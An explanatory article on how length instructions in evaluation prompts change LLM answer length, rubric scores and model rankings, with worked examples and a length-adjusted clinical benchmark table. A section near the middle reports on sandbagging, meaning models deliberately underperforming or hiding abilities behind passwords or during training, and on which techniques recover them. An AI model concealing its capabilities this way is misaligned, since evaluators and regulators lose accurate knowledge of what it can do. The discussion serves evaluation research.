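# Length requirements in evaluation prompts: how they change what AI models write and which model scores higher

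## Why answer length matters when models are scored

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a piece of text called a prompt. Companies, governments and researchers test these models to compare products, track progress, or find out whether a model can do something dangerous. Many tests are open-ended. The evaluator asks for an explanation or a plan, and a grader judges how good the answer is, often by checking how much of the necessary content it contains.

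A model's score depends in part on how much it writes. A 200-word answer has room for fewer facts than a 1,000-word one, and an evaluator can push a model towards either with a single line in the prompt. When Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same clinical cases, both models' scores rose with the length of their answers. This makes it harder to measure what one model can do, and harder still to tell which of two models does better, because the same line may change their scores by different amounts.

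### How an answer becomes a score

The length of a model's final answer hardly affects its score on multiple-choice tests. The benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) includes 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. Each has one correct option, and the scoring checks only whether the model picked it, so two hundred words of commentary don't raise the score. A model may well do better, though, if it works through the problem before choosing.

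An open question has no such answer key. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, points out that several replies may be appropriate for the same patient. The grader, the person or AI model that scores the answer, therefore can't simply compare it with one reference text. Graders usually use a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria scored separately. An AI grader is also called an LLM (large language model) judge.

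*ClinConsensus* (2026) uses a simple form of the procedure, with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each medical case. The grader, an AI model, receives the clinical context, the answer and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. It repeats this for each criterion and never has to form an overall impression of the answer.

Criteria often carry different numbers of points. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, describe the arithmetic for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built on clinicians' questions:

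score = points for the criteria met ÷ maximum points available

Some rubrics also take points away. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), one criterion might reward an answer for naming norovirus as the likely cause of an illness, while another penalises it for suggesting antibiotics against a virus. Zhao and colleagues are stricter and give an answer zero for the whole case if it makes any safety-critical error on their list. Under rubrics like these, adding text can help an answer meet more criteria, but it can also introduce errors that lower the score.

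An answer's completeness is the share of a full answer's content that it includes. If a rubric lists everything a full answer needs, gives each item equal points and has no penalties, an answer's score equals its completeness. Real rubrics only approximate these conditions.

An answer can grow longer without becoming more complete, because padding adds words but no content the task calls for. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describes one way to measure content separately from length. An AI model extracts the factual claims from an unrestricted answer and checks which of them also appear in an answer written under a constraint. The fraction that appear is a measure of content, regardless of word count. However, this method uses the evaluated model's own unrestricted answer as the standard, while completeness depends on what the task requires.

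Graders can also work without a rubric. In a pairwise preference test, the grader reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a model's score is typically the share of comparisons it wins. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) covers both pairwise tasks and tasks where the grader judges a single text for correctness. A preference is harder to audit than a rubric score because nobody has written down what the winning answer had to contain. A longer answer may have won because it covered more or just because it looked more thorough.

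Length bias is a grader's tendency to favour an answer for its length, regardless of its content. It can affect rubric grading too, for instance when a grader ticks a criterion because a passage is long and confident, though the text doesn't quite meet it. But even an unbiased grader will tend to give long answers more points if they contain more of what the rubric lists. Some developers, including OpenAI in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), therefore report length-adjusted scores, which use a formula to correct for answer length.

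### The visible answer and the hidden reasoning

The amount a model writes can include reasoning as well as the answer, because many current models work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI says its reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. According to its developer guide, this reasoning may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), and developers who use the models through the company's programming interface pay for it as output but cannot see it. According to Anthropic's documentation, thinking is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and its text is hidden unless the developer asks for it.

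Answer length means the length of the visible answer only, which is the text the grader reads and what a person means when asking for 900 words. A model can reason for 10,000 tokens and then reply in two sentences, so an evaluator who measures length by billed output tokens will greatly overestimate it for some models.

Developers can also set a technical cap on output. At OpenAI, this cap covers both reasoning and visible text, so a model can reach it before writing any of its answer. A low cap therefore differs from a request for a short answer because it can cut the model off before it finishes.

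### One model, two prompts

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how a small hospital should prepare for a three-day power cut. The rubric has 20 criteria worth one point each, such as fuel for the generator, cold storage for vaccines, and a list of local patients who depend on ventilators at home. The prompt doesn't mention length, so the model writes an answer of its default length, which is 300 words here. The answer meets 12 of the 20 criteria, so its completeness is 60%.

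The evaluator now adds a length requirement to the prompt, an instruction about how long the answer should be: "Write at least 900 words." This is a minimum-length instruction. "Write at most 900 words" would be a maximum-length instruction, and "write about 900 words" would set a target. The model writes 900 words, so its compliance (how closely an answer's length matches the requirement) is perfect. This time it meets 17 criteria, or 85%.

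Both runs use the same model with the same weights, the numbers set during training that hold what the model has learned. Answers vary somewhat between runs even when the prompt is identical, but if the evaluator has repeated both versions often enough to rule out chance, the five extra points come from the change in the prompt. The model was able to mention the vaccines in both runs but left them out of the 300-word answer.

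The longer answer scored higher but took more time to read. The short answer used 25 words per criterion met. The additional 600 words met five more criteria, at 120 words each, and some of those words were probably padding.

A report that gives only "12 out of 20" or only "17 out of 20" is incomplete. In *Frontier Lag*, a study of how academic papers report tests of AI, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue more generally that a statement about what a model can do is "just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it explains how the testers got the model to perform.

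Researchers call that part of the work elicitation, which covers the prompts, settings and tools an evaluator uses to get a model to show what it can do. A length requirement is a form of elicitation, and one of the easiest kinds to use. Most of the examples in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* are more elaborate, such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, or generating several answers and keeping the best one.

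Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that makes it look less capable than it is. The British institute worries about it because a government that underestimates a model may also underestimate what a malicious user could do with it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match the model's expected use.

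Those two demands can conflict over length. 12 fairly describes what hospital managers will get if they type in the bare question. But it is too low as a measure of how much the model knows about power cuts, and two prompts aren't enough to tell whether 17 is too low as well.

### From the instruction to the score

The example hides a chain with three links. The instruction changes the length of the answer. The length changes the content. And both the length and the content can change the score. As a piece of bookkeeping:

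change in score = (added words × new criteria met per added word × points per criterion) + whatever the grader awards for length itself

In the hospital case, 600 added words times 5/600 of a criterion per word times 5 percentage points per criterion gives 25 points, the difference between 60% and 85%. The formula adds nothing else here because this imaginary grader gave credit only for what was in the answer. The formula shouldn't be relied on for much more than this, partly because the number of new criteria met per added word can't stay constant as the answer grows, since the rubric has only 20 criteria.

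Any of the links can fail. The simplest way for an instruction to leave length unchanged is to set a minimum below the model's default. A model that already writes 300 words can meet "Write at least 250 words" without changing anything. A model can also stop well short of the requested length or run far past a target. If adding a length requirement doesn't change the score, the evaluator should first check whether the answers got longer. If they didn't, the test didn't measure the effect of longer answers.

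A model asked for a longer answer may pad it by restating the question, adding general advice about planning ahead, and closing with a summary. It may have nothing else to offer, or any further content may be false. A model may also treat a request for 900 words as a request to be thorough, and so choose different content, some of which would have fitted into 400 words. In that case, the extra length accounts for only part of the change in content, and comparing the 400-word and 900-word prompts alone can't show how large that part is.

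The last step depends on the rubric and the grader. Correct and useful additions don't raise the score if no criterion covers them. RIFT, a classification of rubric flaws that Dixit and Hosseini apply to medical benchmarks, labels a rubric "missing criteria" if it leaves out something the prompt calls for, and "hackable" if an answer can score highly on it without being materially better. A long answer can miss out on credit under a rubric with missing criteria and gain undeserved credit under a hackable one. A model that already meets all 20 criteria in 300 words can't raise its score by writing more.

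Length can also be a scoring criterion itself. JD Health, the platform whose consultations *MedRealMM* uses, holds its physicians to a strict length limit per turn, so the benchmark's rubrics include length limits. A model can therefore lose points for an overlong answer, regardless of its content.

A minimum length changes a ranking only if it affects models differently. If it helped every model meet five more criteria, all their scores would rise and their order would stay the same. But suppose a second model writes 900 words on the hospital question by default and meets 16 criteria. With the bare prompt, it beats the first model by 16 to 12. A 900-word minimum gives it no reason to change its answer, so it stays at 16 while the first model rises to 17 and takes the lead.

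Default length is the easiest of these differences to spot. Two models with the same default length may still respond differently to a length requirement, because one follows the word count and the other ignores it, or because one has more left to add. An AI grader with a length bias may add another difference if it rewards length more in one model's answers than in the other's.

The ranking under the bare prompt can still be valid, though, because it credits the second model for writing a long answer without being asked. The 900-word minimum removes that credit. Someone choosing a model for hospital managers who will never think to ask for 900 words may want to keep it.

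## Deciding what the comparison should measure

In the hospital example, the second model wins under the bare prompt, and the first wins under a 900-word minimum. Both results can be right, because the bare prompt tests how well a model writes when it chooses the length, while the minimum tests how well it writes at 900 words or more. An evaluator has no basis for choosing a prompt before deciding which of these to measure.

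The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark, a prompt or a scoring method (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft practices that also start with this decision in its January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

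### Three aims and the length requirement for each

If an evaluator wants to know what people get in ordinary use, the default response length is part of the result, so the prompt shouldn't mention length unless those people would. The evaluator should also send the prompt the same way those people send their questions, because a chat service can add its own instructions, including instructions to be brief, that aren't included in a direct request through the developer's programming interface.

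Other comparisons measure what a model does under a stated specification. A briefing may have to fit on one page, or a regulator may want a 900-word plan. The prompt should then use the real task's length requirement. An evaluator who doesn't have a figure can collect twenty briefings that hospital managers have used and take their typical length. A round number with no such basis is hard to defend, since one model may do better at 400 words and another at 900. In these comparisons, an answer twice as long as the limit has failed part of the task, however complete it is.

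If the aim is to measure the best a model can do, the evaluator can't know in advance which length requirement to use, so they try several and keep the one that produces the best answers. That may be a high minimum, a request for detail without a specific length, or no requirement at all. The longest answers won't always score highest, particularly if the rubric deducts points for errors.

This search needs its own set of questions, because someone who tries ten length requirements on the same questions and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the prompt is final. The evaluator should also record each version of the prompt and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the final version was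 a fair test.

### Why short answers matter most when the aim is the maximum

Suppose a government wants to establish that a model can't guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. This has to hold for every prompt a determined person might try, so one good answer is enough to disprove it. A poor answer supports it only if the evaluator has worked hard to get a better one. If the procedure takes 2,000 words to describe and the model wrote 300, the low score is very weak evidence that the model can't help.

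The tests that matter most for safety often need long answers. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe evaluations that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built in 2024 to measure how well a model can instruct someone in a scientific task. They expected a good answer to exceed 3,000 tokens, compared with about 300 for the institute's short questions.

Their main scoring method also penalizes omissions heavily. The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes every requirement of the levels below it. The AI grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement the answer doesn't meet. Any score below 5 means the plan lacks something fundamental and would fail. Two plans that omit the same critical component might therefore both get 2, although with that component one would have earned 3 and the other 8. A model that leaves out one sentence for brevity can lose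 six points and have its plan rated unworkable instead of workable. For this reason, Pencharz and colleagues also report a second score that gives partial credit.

A test of usefulness can reward needless length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that long answers can raise scores on the company's health benchmarks without making the model safer or easier to use, and that needless length can make an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. A hospital that picks a model by its best 2,000-word answer may be paying for long answers that its staff will never request or finish reading.

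The consequences of a poorly chosen length requirement therefore depend on what the test measures. In a safety test, requiring answers that are too short can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. A usefulness test that requires overly long answers can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product.

### Finding out why an answer is short

A short answer with a low score has at least six possible causes, and more than one may apply. The easiest checks come first.

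When a model hits a token limit, the answer usually breaks off mid-sentence or the developer's interface reports that the limit was reached. Hidden reasoning can use up the same limit and leave no visible answer at all. An evaluator can check for this by raising the limit and running the question again. How much the limit matters depends on the task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, which allows long runs of reasoning and tool use. On HealthBench, whose questions are much closer to the hospital one, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

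A partial refusal is harder to spot because the model may still write fluently. It might explain general principles and recommend a professional but leave out the steps. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen have their AI grader give one separate mark to both outright refusals and answers that offer a safer alternative but seem reluctant to deal with the question. They also find it useful to calculate the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model attempted. A model that attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 right scores 48% overall and 80% on what it attempted. The 80% may overstate its ability if it declined the hardest questions.

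The International Network recommends reading transcripts to find subtle refusals, and using keyword searches or an AI scanner when there are too many to read. Evaluators can also ask a harmless question of the same form and difficulty. If a model writes 1,200 detailed words about growing a harmless microbe but 200 vague words about growing a dangerous one, a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. Requiring a minimum length may not help with a refusal, because the model can reach 1,200 words by adding warnings.

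If the model did attempt the question, the evaluator should check whether a competent person who saw only the prompt would know that the rubric required this item. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the example of a rubric that requires at least two items from a list of five. That requirement is fair only if the question asks for two.

In a harder case, Pencharz and colleagues asked models for a plan to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide. Their rubric required the plan to name the exact vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Many plans relied on a generic vector, and the AI grader tended to accept this. Human experts who kept to the rubric downgraded more than 70% of a small sample of plans that the grader had judged workable, often because the exact vector wasn't named. It isn't obvious who was right. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes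 success more likely, and how much detail even a human expert would volunteer in reply to such a general request. An evaluator who wants the vector named can ask for that, which is more direct than asking for 900 words.

A model sometimes gives a brief answer even when the prompt is clear, perhaps because its training favoured concise ones. A follow-up that contains no new information, such as "Is there anything you would add?", can test for this. Pencharz and colleagues use fixed follow-up questions that contain no subject knowledge, to roughly imitate a user pressing for more detail. If the model then supplies the missing items, it had them available and left them out of its first answer.

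If the follow-up produces only padding, the model may lack further knowledge. The evaluator can then ask about each missing item directly, such as how the hospital should keep its vaccines cold. Wrong answers over several runs point to a gap in knowledge. A right answer is harder to interpret because the new question mentions the vaccines, and the original test partly measured whether the model would bring them up unprompted. A model can have detailed knowledge of refrigeration and still plan poorly for a power cut.

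A model could also fail every one of these checks on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. They can't easily measure how well they detect it in ordinary models, because they don't know what ability, if any, the model is hiding. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can see which techniques recover it without the password.

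They hid the abilities with standard password-locking and with a new method designed to be harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (further training on examples) recovered what the new method had hidden. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

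Open-ended answers are probably closer to the coding task, because the model has to produce the content instead of recognising it among the options. If so, an evaluator who only varies the prompt, including its length requirement, could miss an ability that a model is hiding. The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, since its models were built to hide things. Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to reveal a hidden ability either. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model may also conceal its abilities during training if it recognises that the training is meant to draw them out.

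For most comparisons on ordinary questions, evaluators should spend more of their time on the first five causes. An evaluator who concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability should say if they tested it only with prompts, because "we couldn't get it to do this by prompting" is a weaker finding than "it can't do this".

### How governments and developers state their aim

The AI Security Institute wants to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities", and it cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

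Its staff members Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that they would ideally repeat the elicitation for each type of user, with only the tools and techniques that such a user could realistically get. In practice they did it once, with as wide a range of techniques as possible, which they call a compromise. The result estimates what a highly skilled person could get from the model, but doesn't show how much of that a beginner would get.

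OpenAI uses different settings for different aims. In its August 2026 update, it ran its safety evaluations, which cover topics such as disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it offers users, because those settings account for the vast majority of use. It ran its capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI notes that the safety results still don't represent average use, because it deliberately filled those tests with difficult cases.

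In the update, OpenAI says it runs the capability tests at maximum effort to get an "upper bound" on capabilities, but later calls the evaluations a "lower bound" because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and "lower bound" is the safer reading. A model can do at least what it did in the test, and other changes might still improve its results even with one setting at its maximum.

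The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced general-purpose models. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk of sandbagging, and must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also give their evaluators enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. The appendix on elicitation has no rule about answer length, but it lists prompt engineering among the techniques to use.

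The glossary of the EU chapter ties elicitation to the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The International Network defines the word more loosely, saying that elicitation "does not always mean" looking for the upper bound and that the right level depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. This difference fits their purposes, since the EU chapter deals with severe risks from a small number of models, while the network's guidance also covers a company that wants to know how well a model will serve its customers.

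### When the maximum is the wrong standard

There is a reasonable case for always measuring the maximum. A default score depends partly on the developer's choices about length, which a user can override with one line. Elicitation can also matter more than the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on certain tasks than changing the model version. Techniques that require an expert today may also be standard features of chat products next year, so a maximum may be a better guide to future use than a default score.

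But a maximum score is meaningful only with limits on what the evaluator may do. As Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out, anyone can get a score of 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt. A minimum length reveals much less of the answer, but a long prompt that lists every topic the rubric covers comes close to supplying it. The evaluator has to decide whose maximum to measure, and what knowledge and resources that person would have.

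This matters even for dangerous abilities. Suppose one model scores 90% on a hazardous task after an expert has spent a week on the prompt, but only 20% when asked plainly. Another scores 85% either way. The second gives a novice far more help, even though its maximum is lower. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about computing budgets. It reports large gains on several benchmarks from budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual, but argues that results at low budgets also matter because they indicate how accessible an ability is and what people with few resources could do with it.

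The maximum is also the wrong measure of how a model usually behaves. To measure how often a chatbot mishandles conversations with people in distress, an evaluator should reproduce the conditions in which those conversations happen rather than look for the best reply an expert could get from the model.

Maximum elicitation is therefore the right standard for a claim that a model can't do something, provided the evaluator states whose resources the test assumes. Claims about what users receive should be tested under default conditions, and claims about a particular job should be tested with that job's specification. Running both the bare prompt and the best one found is often useful, because the gap between their scores shows how much the result depends on the prompt. For the hospital, the first model's gap is at least five of 20 criteria, and a note telling managers to ask for a detailed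 plan might recover most of them without a change of model.

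## What a request for a longer answer adds

An evaluator can run a small pilot test to check whether length affects scores on a task before choosing a length requirement. The same model answers the same questions under three prompts, one asking for a concise answer, one that doesn't mention length and one asking for detail. The evaluator then plots score against length.

### A pilot test with three prompts

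The prompts should differ only in their length instructions. The reasoning setting, token limit, rubric and grader stay the same, and the questions come from the set reserved for tuning. Because answers vary between runs, the evaluator should run each question several times with each prompt, recording the visible answer's length and score each time.

If the lengths did change, the evaluator can average length and score for each prompt, which gives three points per model. The slope of a line through them is the score gained per added word. To see how much the slope depends on the choice of questions, the evaluator can draw a new set of the same size at random from the pilot questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the slope. Each question's answers under all three prompts stay together. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the interval containing the middle 95% of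 the slopes. If the whole interval is above zero, asking for more text probably raises scores on questions like these.

Suppose the concise prompt produces a 150-word answer to the hospital question that meets 8 of the 20 criteria, the default produces a 300-word answer that meets 12, and the detailed prompt produces a 900-word answer that meets 17. A straight line fitted to these points rises by about 5.5 percentage points per 100 words, but the actual score rises by about 13 points per 100 words between the first two answers and by only about 4 between the last two. The line would also predict a score of nearly 150% for a 2,000-word answer, so the evaluator should look at the points themselves and not extend the line beyond them.

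Every model in the comparison needs its own pilot, because the slope may differ from one model to the next.

Researchers can also compare existing answers of different lengths without running new prompts. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, reports this comparison for 525 answers on HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters had a mean score of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The paper attributes the short answers' lower scores to missing required content. That may be right, but the short answers may also have been replies to different kinds of question.

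Length is a less reliable guide to an answer's score when the answers come from different models. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six AI graders, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. The answer that covered more criteria was usually the longer one. But one model's answers averaged about 230 characters and had a mean score of 0.875, while another's averaged about 520 characters and had a mean score of 0.868, because the second model used more words to say as much.

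Other correlations are weaker. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 between length and rubric score for two AI research agents, and attributed them to longer reports covering more criteria. On summaries of legal cases, *Gavel* (2026) found that length explained only a small fraction of the differences in score within a model family. A pilot avoids much of this confusion because the same model answers the same questions at each length.

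### The experiment on Med Evidence Bench

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot of this kind on Med Evidence Bench, their benchmark of clinical reasoning. They randomly selected a third of its open-ended items, 406 in all. Of these, 284 were standardized scenarios, which state the clinical question and the facts needed to answer it. The other 122 were real-world scenarios, which present a complete laboratory report and require the model to identify the problem.

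Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered every item under three prompts. The default was "Please interpret the report". The concise version added "concisely but completely", and the third was for "a detailed interpretation". None of the prompts included a word count.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer had 505.5 characters under the concise prompt and 1,904.5 under the detailed one. Qwen3.8-Max wrote more under both, with medians of 823.5 and 2,518.5. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose with length. These are the gains per 1,000 added characters, with 95% intervals:

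| Scenarios | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized | 0.079 (0.056–0.104) | 0.042 (0.024–0.060) |
| Real-world | 0.052 (0.033–0.071) | 0.057 (0.033–0.083) |

The average of the four slopes is 0.058. At that rate, switching from concise to detailed answers would raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 0.08, while only 0.011 separated the models ranked second and fourth on the standardized scenarios. The slopes also suggest that some models gain more from length than others, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost twice as much per character as Qwen3.8-Max on those scenarios.

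The slope of 0.058 shouldn't be applied to other tests. The benchmark is in Chinese, and a Chinese character holds more information than an English letter. The slope would also change with a different rubric.

Zhao and colleagues then used the average slope to adjust the scores of ten models that had answered all 1,217 open-ended items under the default prompt:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000575 × (answer length − reference length)

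The reference length is the median length of default answers across the ten models, which is 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. Answers lose points for being longer than this and gain points for being shorter. No score can fall below zero, and an answer that got zero for a safety-critical error stays at zero.

| Model | Standardized: mean characters | Score before → after | Rank before → after | Real-world: mean characters | Score before → after | Rank before → after |
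|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 0.658 → 0.658 | 1 → 1 | 1,467 | 0.374 → 0.386 | 2 → 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 0.453 → 0.407 | 2 → 4 | 2,503 | 0.252 → 0.215 | 7 → 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 0.448 → 0.426 | 3 → 3 | 2,059 | 0.213 → 0.197 | 9 → 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 0.442 → 0.456 | 4 → 2 | 1,448 | 0.345 → 0.358 | 3 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 0.378 → 0.376 | 5 → 6 | 2,301 | 0.226 → 0.202 | 8 → 8 |
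| GPT-5.6-sol | 749 | 0.374 → 0.398 | 6 → 5 | 1,217 | 0.313 → 0.341 | 5 → 5 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,488 | 0.363 → 0.352 | 7 → 7 | 2,178 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 1 → 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 880 | 0.322 → 0.338 | 8 → 9 | 1,431 | 0.328 → 0.344 | 4 → 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 676 | 0.318 → 0.346 | 9 → 8 | 1,816 | 0.253 → 0.248 | 6 → 6 |
| Spark X2 | 1,320 | 0.292 → 0.288 | 10 → 10 | 1,586 | 0.182 → 0.189 | 10 → 10 |

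The real-world ranking stayed the same. On the standardized scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, lost second place to Kimi-K3, whose answers were less than half as long. Pooling the two sets makes the change look bigger, because Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro then falls from fourth to seventh. Length doesn't explain Baichuan-M4's large lead on the standardized scenarios, because its answers there were close to the reference length.

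On the standardized scenarios, the August release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about half as much as the April preview and scored 0.06 lower. Adjusting for length removes half of that gap. An evaluator who looked only at raw scores might conclude that the update had made the model less capable, when part of the drop may come from a briefer default style. On the real-world scenarios, the August release again wrote less but scored higher.

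Zhao and colleagues warn that their slope mixes two effects, because the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length. This is a serious concern with their rubrics. Many criteria require an answer to name a supporting source, such as a clinical guideline, but the default prompt has no such instruction. A model may respond to "detailed" by citing sources and earn those points with one extra sentence. The slope then includes that gain in the effect of length, and the adjustment uses the slope to deduct points from every long answer.

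They also estimated the slope from two models and applied it to ten, so they describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length. Each slope rests on only three average points. Each model answered each item once per prompt, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

Two more prompts would help separate length from content. One could ask for everything a hospital manager needs to know in at most 300 words, and the other for about 900 words with no mention of detail. If the first brings most of the improvement, the gain comes mainly from asking for thoroughness, but if only the second does, it probably comes from the extra space. The separation won't be perfect, since a high word count may also lead a model to be more thorough.

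### Measuring completeness

A total score can hide the effects of length. If a longer answer gains points by meeting three more criteria but loses as many for errors, its total doesn't change, although a reader would notice both the new content and the mistakes. The evaluator should therefore record each answer's errors separately from the share of required content it covers.

With a good rubric, the first figure is the share of points earned on the criteria that ask for content, excluding those for tone or formatting. The rubric can still miss useful material. *Gavel* checks for this by measuring how much of a summary falls outside its checklist. If that share rises in longer answers, the answers may be padded or the rubric may have gaps, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

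Writing rubrics takes experts' time. Another approach is to compare the facts in an answer with those in a reference text. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of reference facts that the answer covers. Matching is hard because an answer may spread one reference fact over several sentences, and the number of combinations a grader might have to check grows exponentially with the number of facts in the answer.

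Some questions have no agreed list of facts. Nobody can say exactly what belongs in a reply to "Tell me about the Hendra virus". Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed a measure for such cases in 2024, called F1@K. It came with SAFE, a procedure that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one with Google searches. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopted the measure, sets out the calculation:

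precision = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

recall = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported facts that counts as a full answer. An answer with no supported facts gets zero.

Suppose a short answer has 20 supported facts and 2 unsupported ones, while a longer answer has 50 and 14.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
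|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (20 supported, 2 unsupported) | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Long (50 supported, 14 unsupported) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The longer answer scores clearly higher than the shorter one at K = 64 but lower at K = 20, although neither answer has changed. At K = 20, both have full recall, so the longer answer's 30 extra supported facts can't raise recall, while its 12 extra unsupported ones still lower precision. The longer answer overtakes the shorter one between K = 23 and K = 24.

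A high K can also reward guessing. If the short answer gains ten more facts, of which only three are supported, its F1@64 rises from 0.47 to 0.48. While an answer has fewer than K supported facts, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2 × supported facts ÷ (all facts + K)

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer at K = 64, a 24% chance is enough. At K = 20, adding the same ten facts would lower its score from 0.95 to 0.84.

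K should therefore reflect how many facts the reader wants, but evaluators have often set it in other ways. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of facts in the tested models' own answers, so adding a few wordy models can change every model's score. *FactAlign* (2024) sets K at 100 and, like SAFE, adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. Its scores measure how models perform when asked for long answers, and may be a poor guide to their default answers.

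*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses F1@K, defends K on practical grounds, arguing that nobody can define the complete set of facts expected in an open-ended answer. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call a fixed target "inherently brittle" because the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail requested. They retrieve documents about the question and extract a list of facts. An AI grader gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its relevance to the question and one for how central it is to the topic. Their weighted recall gives more credit for covering highly rated facts, so an answer that misses an important fact can't easily make up for it with many trivial ones.

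Before applying the weights, Jafari and colleagues compared six models, none of them recent. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and covered 44.4% of those facts. GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% with only 5.2 claims per fact. Precision was low for both, at 28.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38.6% for GPT-4o mini, but this measure counts a claim as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it, even if it is true. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality.

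This method depends on finding the right documents, and the grader can misjudge importance. When a comparison uses a modest number of questions, an expert's rubric is still easier to check. F1@K is more useful when there are thousands of questions and no rubrics, provided the evaluator reports K and shows whether the ranking changes at a lower and a higher value.

### What the extra words contain

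Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, examined what long answers are made of. They developed six categories after reading 300 answers, then labelled passages in another 500 from ten models. Their average shares, in tokens, were:

| Category | What it covers | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | The shortest direct reply, right or wrong | About 42% |
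| Additional information | Useful context beyond the reply | About 21% |
| Explanation | Reasoning or steps behind the reply | About 11.5% |
| Conversation | Politeness and offers of more help | About 5% |
| Redundant information | Repetition and closing summaries | About 2% (the remainder) |
| Irrelevant information | Text unrelated to the question | About 18% |

The last three categories, about a quarter of the text, are padding on almost any task. Additional information and explanations can be padding or earn points, depending on the question. Someone who asks for the capital of France doesn't need a paragraph on its museums, but a hospital manager probably wants to know why the vaccines have to stay cold.

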